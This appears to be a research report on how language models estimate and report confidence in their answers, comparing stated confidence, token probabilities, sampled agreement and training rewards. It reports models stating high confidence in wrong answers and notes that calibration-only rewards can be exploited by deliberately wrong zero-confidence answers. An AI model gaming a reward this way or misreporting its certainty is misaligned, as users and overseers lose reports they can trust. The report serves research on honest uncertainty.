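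One proposed remedy is to present the model's answer as part of the user's message before asking how confident the model is. This improved calibration without retraining, in some cases beyond that of the base model. But three of every four options in the main test were wrong, so the correct average confidence was 25%, and almost anything that lowered confidence in every option would have improved the result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear separation between the model's confidence in right options and in wrong ones. The remedy therefore reduces overconfidence, but there is little evidence that it helps a reader find the errors.

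This bias affects ordinary users who check a chatbot's reply by asking "how sure are you?", because the reply is in the assistant's turn, where answers received higher ratings.

### Text compared with proteins

A confidence head like AlphaFold's would be harder to train for chat answers, in four respects.

| | Protein structures | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | Residues, known from the input sequence | Claims, which the model chooses as it writes |
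| Error measure | Distances that a computer can calculate | A judgement about truth, completeness and relevance |
| Labels | About 230,000 experimental structures, each covering many residues | Checks of individual claims, often by people |
| Truth | A deposited structure that rarely changes | Facts that can depend on the date, the place and the user's meaning |

Someone has to divide an answer into claims before scoring it. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" could count as one claim or two, and two people who divide a long answer differently can get different error rates from the same text. A chat model can also leave out a difficult claim, whereas AlphaFold has to place every residue, including those whose positions it can't predict reliably.

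Errors in chat answers are also hard to measure. A protein residue predicted 3 Å from its true position is further off than one predicted 1 Å away, but the seriousness of an error in text can depend on what the reader needs. A biography that gives Einstein's birth year as 1878, one year too early, might be close enough for a casual reader but useless for someone filling in a form. Other answers contain only true statements but mislead by omission, like those Full Fact criticized for leaving out differences between the UK's four nations.

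These difficulties make text laborious to label. A computer can score a new protein model against old structures, but Full Fact's team had to write benchmark answers and read the replies to 22 questions for a first report. Labels for text can also go out of date. If a government changes a benefit rate on 1 April, an answer that was right in March becomes wrong.

The contrast between proteins and text has exceptions. Fold-switching proteins have two correct shapes, and AlphaFold's confidence scores are unreliable for them. Some text is almost as easy to check as a predicted protein structure, because a computer can verify a sum, run a program against tests, or compare a date with a reliable database.

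### A limit of language or a choice of design

These differences support the view that open-ended text rules out an equivalent of pLDDT. Giving each sentence a confidence score would require a settled way to divide answers into claims, a definition of error that holds across all the subjects people ask about, and labels from each of them. The strongest calibration results for base models don't remove this objection, because they come from multiple-choice tests, where the elements to score are fixed, each answer is a single letter, and an answer key already exists. Good calibration on these tests is weak evidence that a model would be calibrated on individual sentences in a biography.

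The opposing view is that usable signals already exist, and that chatbots lack confidence marks because of how companies train and design them. Base models become reasonably well calibrated as a by-product of learning to predict text, but they lose much of that calibration in a later stage of training that developers control. Google stopped returning token probabilities, though OpenAI still provides them for some models when reasoning is off. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues substantially changed models' confidence ratings just by moving an answer to a different part of the conversation.

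Developers can also estimate reliability without special access by sending the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, even if the interface returns only one answer per request. But if the model repeats a common falsehood, the answers will agree even though they are wrong.

The first view is right about a universal score as precise as pLDDT, because nobody has the labels to train or test one, but that doesn't justify leaving every part of every answer unmarked. Dates, names, amounts and rules are short claims that people can check, and many of the errors Full Fact found were in claims of this kind. In one field, such as UK benefits, a developer could collect enough labelled examples of these claims to test whether a score separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

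The second view is weaker when it depends on any available number being a usable signal. A product that displayed raw token probabilities would mark the words "New South Wales" as nearly certain in a wrong answer about Australia's capital. One that displayed a model's rating of its own reply would pass on the bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured. Companies could show something better, but they would first have to build it and test it against fact-checked claims.

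## Measuring confidence in a whole answer

A short answer to a single question is the easiest kind of text to score because it counts as one element and a grader can usually mark it right or wrong. Researchers have four main ways to give it a confidence score.

| Method | What goes in | Calculation | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The question and a request for a probability | None, apart from finding the number in the reply | A few tokens | Text |
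| Token probability | The answer, or the word "true" after a question about the answer | The probability of those tokens | None, or one short run | Token probabilities |
| Sampled agreement | The same question, several times | How far the answers agree in meaning | Often ten full answers, plus comparisons between them | Text |
| Internal classifier | Numbers from inside the model, and labelled examples | A probability from a small trained classifier | Almost none per answer, once someone has collected the labels | The model's files |

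For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers are mostly limited to the two methods that need only text.

### Asking the model for a number

One extra sentence in the prompt can ask a model for its confidence, either alongside the question or in a second turn after the answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested both, along with phrases such as "almost certain", which were converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often improved calibration, just as people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first. On a set of science exam questions, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.201 with one guess to 0.056 with four.

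Stated confidence tends to be coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on one dataset, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. When many answers share the same score, a user can't tell from the score which of them to check first.

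Token probabilities can restore some of the lost detail. If a model would write 95 with a probability of 70% and 85 with a probability of 30%, the weighted average is 92. AlphaFold calculates pLDDT the same way. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this weighted average ranked answers better than the stated number. The method needs no extra runs, but it requires access to token probabilities.

### Reading token probabilities

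The probability of an answer shrinks with every token, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. For a four-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.32 and the geometric mean is 0.75. The mean corrects for length, but different wordings of the same answer still split the probability among them.

Asking the model whether a proposed answer is true avoids this problem, because the score is the probability of a single token. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) extended the prompt with other answers the model had generated to the same question and up to 20 worked examples marked true or false.

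Neither score works well once the model has written out its reasoning and reached an answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to test token probabilities against correctness, then noticed this problem in their design.

### Sampling several answers

The simplest form of sampled agreement is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. Farquhar and colleagues use a related measure, semantic entropy, which takes account of how the remaining answers are distributed. It has three steps:

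1. **Sample.** Put the same question to the model ten times, changing only the random seed.
2. **Group by meaning.** Compare each new answer with the first answer in each existing group. If each implies the other, given the question, the new answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. A language model makes these judgements.
3. **Compute the entropy.** For each group, multiply its share of the answers, *p*, by the natural logarithm of *p*. Add the results and reverse the sign.

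Suppose the question is which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six answers name KRAS G12C, which is correct, three name KRAS G12D, and one names something else. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. With ten answers, it ranges from 0, when all of them agree, to ln 10, or 2.30, when no two agree. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses five answers and logarithms to base 2, so its values range from 0 to 2.32 bits. A value of 0.90 therefore means little without the number of samples and the unit.

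The entropy score describes the whole question, so "G12C" and "G12D" both get 0.90. Scoring each answer by its share of the total would give them 60% and 30%. The two measures can also rank questions differently. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is 0.69, lower than in the sotorasib example, even though the most common answer has a smaller share (50% rather than 60%).

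Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open-weight models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld any accompanying passages to make the questions harder. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for the probability of "true" and 0.691 for entropy calculated over exact wordings. The main version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its token probabilities, but a version that only counts answers, as in the example above, did about as well.

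The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that don't conflict. One model was asked several times when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these into separate groups, so the entropy was high.

A more basic weakness is that the method cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time, such as a common misconception it learned from its training data. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of −1 × ln 1, which is 0, the same as ten identical right answers. Weather ensembles have the same weakness when every member starts from the same wrong sea temperature. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. Their AUROC of 0.790 covers errors of every kind, which suggests that confabulations were common in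 the models they tested. Those models date from 2023, and newer ones may make a different mix of mistakes.

### Training a classifier on the model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A researcher can record the activations for a few hundred answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. This is the closest of the four methods to AlphaFold's confidence head, which also learns from known errors.

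This classifier is weak because it depends on labelled examples. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the final layer's activations for 400 questions from each set, and its average AUROC was 0.687. It performed worse when the training and test questions came from different sets. That drop matters more than the average because developers rarely know in advance what users will ask.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a simple classifier used the activations of Google's Gemma 4 31B just after it answered a question to predict whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of about 0.66. Combining the model's token probability with two forms of stated confidence predicted correctness equally well. The classifier therefore found little extra information about correctness in the activations, at least in that model and at that point in the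 text.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid method that estimates semantic entropy from the model's activations, which avoids the compute needed to generate several answers. But a classifier that learns to imitate semantic entropy should, like semantic entropy itself, miss mistakes the model makes consistently.

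### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. They preregistered their plan of analysis. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That average combines opposite errors. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where they got only 58.6% right. On science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have observed the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect.

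Exams differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It estimates the age at death and gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the real probability for any estimate.

| Margin | Mean stated confidence | Real probability |
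|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The real probability rises by 82 percentage points from the hardest version to the easiest, but the models' stated confidence rises by only 46. Any noisy estimate of one's own accuracy tends to change too little in this way, so the effect needs no special explanation, such as a wish to please the user.

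The five reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between stated and real probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3 averaged 80% confidence for guesses that had a 53% chance of being right. Reasoning may not account for the whole difference, because some of the chat models were smaller or older. LifeEval is an unusually favourable test, since a model that has memorised the life tables can calculate the answer. In a more controlled comparison, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, so more reasoning helped only up to a point.

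Because of the hard–easy effect, a model that is 9 points overconfident on one exam may be underconfident on an easier one. Subtracting 9 points from its confidence in every answer would then make it even more underconfident on easy questions.

### Good calibration with poor ranking

Tao and colleagues compared 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from physics to law. They tested three confidence scores that need only one answer per question: the token probability, a confidence number stated by the model, and a rating of the answer's wording. To get the wording score, a separate language model rated how much doubt each reply expressed through phrases like "probably" and "might".

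For each score, they checked whether models with a lower ECE also had a higher AUROC. The correlation was generally weak, and close to zero for the wording score, so a low ECE was a poor guide to how well a model's scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy didn't predict the quality of the confidence scores either. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but had poor confidence scores, while a Qwen3 reasoning model whose accuracy was about 15 points lower had some of the best.

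On average, the wording score had the best ECE and the best AUROC, by roughly 10%. This is surprising, because a developer can change a chatbot's tone with a single instruction. But Tao and colleagues checked the judging model only in a small experiment. They also found that the judging model gave low confidence scores to replies that ignored the instructions, which small models often produce and which are often wrong. Those low scores help to catch errors, but they aren't evidence that models hedge when their answers are more likely to be wrong.

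All three scores separated right answers from wrong ones better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history. They are therefore likely to be less helpful for checking facts than for checking calculations.

### What stated confidence predicts

A model's stated confidence does not seem to be a report of its token probabilities, because the two barely rise and fall together. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models rate their answers from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks. The ratings' average correlation with the answers' token probabilities was 0.135. Adding cues such as criticism or approval to the prompt raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the token probabilities.

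Kumaran tested whether a model's stated confidence predicts its later decision to give or withhold an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. In the first phase, the model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and had to either commit to it, which meant showing the answer to an imaginary user, or reply "I don't know". This choice wasn't mentioned in the first phase. The experiment used eight models, four of them reasoning models, and question sets that ranged from general knowledge to expert-level problems.

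Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each confidence score. One measured how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other measured how well it separated answers the model later committed to from those it withheld. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence had an average AUROC 0.16 higher for predicting the model's decision than for predicting correctness. For token probability, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

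Noise in stated confidence could explain such a gap. If stated confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness, and the model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, the rating will perfectly predict whether the model answers but only roughly predict whether the answer is correct. Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

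This argument assumes that token probability captures nearly all the information about correctness in the model's confidence. That is plausible for the non-reasoning models, where token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. It is doubtful for the reasoning models, where stated confidence was the better predictor in four of seven comparisons. The gap was just as large in the reasoning models, but its cause is less certain.

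Gemma 4's activations fit the commitment reading. A classifier using activations from before the model saw the second prompt predicted its later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.66 for predicting correctness. Shifting the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers.

Stated confidence can still help predict correctness, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. But these results mean that asking a model "how sure are you?" and then "do you want to stand by that?" gives a user much less than two independent checks. A model should also abstain more readily when the penalty for a wrong answer rises, even though its stated probability should stay the same. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied this penalty and found that several frontier models did not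 adjust how readily they abstained.

### Stated confidence against token probability

Tian and colleagues' 2023 paper is usually cited for the claim that chat models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of both methods on questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions. In each cell, the first figure is for the model's answer probability and the second is for its stated confidence with a single guess.

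| Model | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

Stated confidence has the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 cells. But Tian and colleagues could not read token probabilities from most of these models, so they estimated the answer probability by sampling ten answers and counting how many matched the most common one. They were therefore comparing stated confidence with what this report calls sampled agreement. Stated confidence did less well at ranking answers. On the answers each method was most confident in, sampling was more accurate on trivia for GPT-4, Claude 1 and Llama 2, while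 stated confidence was much more accurate on misconceptions for GPT-4.

Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* how much such comparisons depend on procedure. They ran Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a guess and a probability, on five small open-weight models and four question sets, giving 20 settings. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. One version used only the question, and another used the full prompt that had produced the answer.

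| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence clearly beat token probability on AUROC in the first version but lost to it in the second, although the answers were identical. The average ECE hardly changed because large shifts in individual settings canceled out. The token probabilities averaged 0.149 after the question alone and were mostly too low. They averaged 0.732 after the original prompt and were too high in every setting, which hurt calibration less where the model was usually right. The better method changed in eight of the 20 settings under each measure. The shift also appeared in four larger models.

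The original prompt seems the better choice, because the probability then describes the answer under the conditions that produced it. With that prompt, token probability was the better score on both measures in Kim and Kang's models. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama models, but their token probabilities were inflated by the written reasoning that came before the answer.

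Other choices of procedure also affect the results. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of answers rejected, and sampled agreement ranked first or last depending on whether they joined the points with steps or straight lines. Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved the calibration of Qwen3 models, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it worsened calibration in models from the same family.

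Tian and colleagues' result therefore still holds for calibration in several 2023 models, measured against ten samples, but it doesn't show that a model's stated confidence is generally a better guide than its token probabilities. Where token probabilities are available, a developer has to test both with the actual task and prompt.

### Results on newer models

Stated confidence has become the standard way to measure calibration in leading models, partly because it works through any interface. Scale AI, for example, uses it to report a calibration error beside each model's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

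In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Luis Sánchez of the company Toryx audited several flagship models from 2026, first giving them an easy quiz on reading charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and got 97.1% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3% and getting 97.1% right, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, stating 97.8% and getting 84.3% right.

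In a harder test, the models had to find answers in a folder of invented financial documents, most of them irrelevant. Accuracy fell to between 67.5% and 80.5%, and Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test had only 41 questions, each run three times, and some of its other conclusions depended on the grading method. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on averages like GPT-5.6 Sol's on the quiz.

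Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, set a much harder task. In August 2026 they had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each, then spent up to three weeks working on them. Khaitan and colleagues dropped 13 that had already been solved or were faultily stated. The model settled nine of the other 87, with computer-checked proofs.

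| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's mean stated probability of success was 61.7%, but it solved 10.3% of the problems. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. The design explains part of this overconfidence. The model forecast its success before any attempt, which is a different task from rating a finished answer. It also chose the problems using its own estimates, so the list favoured conjectures whose difficulty it had underestimated.

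The confidence ratings were much more useful for ranking the conjectures than as probabilities of success. The AUROC was 0.714, but this figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them closely related. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures rated 75% or higher (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time to pursue only a few of these problems would have done well to start with the highest-rated ones.

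## Training a model to report its own chance of being right

Developers usually reward a language model for right answers, not for accurate confidence, which encourages guessing. If a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while declining scores nothing. The model's best policy is therefore to answer every question.

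A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If the chance of being right is p and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 50%, 3 points when t is 75%, and 9 points when t is 90%. With t at 90%, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

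### The case against accuracy scores

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to explain why models still state falsehoods after post-training. They first show that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to decline to answer such questions, but developers choose their data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give no credit for declining.

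Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10, but its instructions could put "I don't know" at 3 or 4, below a fair reply with factual errors at 5 or 6. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and hold back when they are.

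*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same incentive in four other benchmarks, but notes that it is stronger in multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. In an open-ended test, a guess raises the expected score only if the model has some chance of being right.

The idea that leaderboards lead models to guess is an inference about how companies work, and nobody has measured how much of the guessing it explains. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower claim, that accuracy scores make a useful safeguard look bad. They put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from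 the published accuracy and net scores (right minus wrong), so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right / wrong / declined | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of three models' wrong answers and a third of Claude's, but all four models would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

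### Knowing more or declining more

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers about equally often, but Gemini answered nearly every question and was usually right, while Claude declined a third of them. Claude's caution hid some of what it knew, since it got 46% right instead of 37% when instructed to always answer. That implies it would have been right on only about a quarter of the questions it had declined, so declining them was mostly sensible.

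OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. Kalai and colleagues give figures for the smaller GPT-5-mini showing where the improvement came from.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when told always to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

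GPT-5-mini's error rate was 56 percentage points lower than that of its predecessor, o4-mini, although it had barely more knowledge. Nearly all of the reduction came from declining to answer. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still have ranked o4-mini higher.

Results for 2026 models also show that a model can know a lot and still seldom decline questions it cannot answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates a hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience benchmark as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy recorded on the test at the time, 57%, but according to the website Live in the Future it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of the rest. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that rate for an unreleased Google model, the lowest among models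 with at least 45% accuracy. Because the measure leaves out right answers, greater knowledge alone could not explain the 4.2%. Gemini 4 Carbon must have declined, or only partly answered, about 96% of the questions it did not get right.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model that often declines to answer is not necessarily weighing its chances of being right. The four leading models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but smaller models may react mainly to the prompt's wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average, and 91% when the prompt included a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one point, although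 a higher threshold should make a model decline more often.

Moon also showed these models a candidate answer, told them how likely it was to be right, and asked whether to give it. Their decisions still barely depended on the threshold, so lacking a good estimate of their chances was only part of the problem.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold of 50% or 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it had not been trained on, the model answered 17% of questions, when it should have answered more than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. Training on four thresholds corrected this ordering, but the behaviour remained fragile. At 75%, adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions answered from a few per cent or less to 93%. A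 model from the Qwen family did better, beating a policy of always declining at the 75% threshold, which it had not been trained on.

A simpler approach is to give the model a fixed reward for "I don't know" during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models. But this means the developer sets one level of caution for every user. A doctor checking a dose and a player in a pub quiz need different confidence thresholds, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one. If the model instead reports its probability of being right, each user can apply their own threshold.

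### A reward for honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning has a model try out answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence q, then subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward for being right:

reward = 1[right] − (q − 1[right])²

Here 1[right] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

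p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)²

The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, p, as with the Brier score alone. The expected reward is then p², which is higher for answers more likely to be right.

Suppose the model can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance. If it reports those chances honestly, the average reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. Claiming 100% confidence in the first answer lowers its average reward to 0.20.

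Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the honest 60% answer would receive an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive none. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could be exploited this way. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one recreates the problem, even though both scores are strictly proper. The honest 60% answer would then have an average reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the zero for a deliberate error. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer.

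The reward is also closely related to the penalty thresholds. On an equivalent scale, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining to answer earns the threshold t. If we score one question at every threshold from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever q exceeds t, its average score is q × 1[right] + (1 − q²)/2. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives the reward above, so training on this reward is in effect training for every threshold at once.

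### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight base model, on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the HotpotQA examples, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They then tested each trained model on five or six unfamiliar question sets covering subjects such as trivia, science and common sense.

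| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
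| Mathematics: with Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the familiar tasks, the Brier penalty greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Rewarding only right answers made calibration on unfamiliar tasks worse than before training. The Brier penalty roughly halved the calibration error there, but the error remained large.

Training improved discrimination less than calibration. On HotpotQA, the AUROC rose from 0.50 with the ordinary reward to 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 from the ordinary model's token probabilities. The Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for stating 62.1% for every answer. Much of the gain therefore came from getting the overall level of confidence right, and less from telling right answers from wrong ones. On the unfamiliar tasks, though, the AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for token probabilities and 0.58 for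 a separate model of the same size trained to predict errors.

The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Dropping the analysis raised the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut output length by more than half. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis, without the new reward, only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

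Other researchers have had trouble repeating this success. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to use a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the longest run, average stated confidence stayed between 91 and 93% while accuracy varied between 69 and 81%. These runs had little tuning, so they show only that the method can stall. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that this may happen because the model learns only from confidence values it already produces. If a model almost never writes "40%", training has few chances to reward that value when it would be correct.

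A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier penalty but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes another, DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the confidence number separately because the two goals can conflict during training.

### What models learn about themselves

A model that is well calibrated on a test may have learned to recognize when it is right, or only when it is sure. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) distinguished between the two in ten small open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions on arithmetic, medicine, science and other academic subjects.

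For each question, the model's accuracy was the probability it gave to the right option. Its consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were, from 0 if all options were equally likely to 1 if one option had all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it prefers, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

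Yax and colleagues then trained a copy of each model to predict the original's accuracy from the question and answer options, before any answer was generated. A small added component computed the prediction from the copy's activations, and training penalized the squared error. The copy could no longer answer questions, so it worked more like a separate confidence head than a chatbot that rates itself. To test whether the predictions would work on new subjects, they kept whole subjects out of training. The medical models, for example, were trained on 18 subjects, including surgery and pharmacology, and tested on new questions about eyes, skin and physiology.

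Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04. After training, the average correlation on the held-out subjects was 0.73. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of training, because the first figure comes from percentages the models wrote and the second from the added component.

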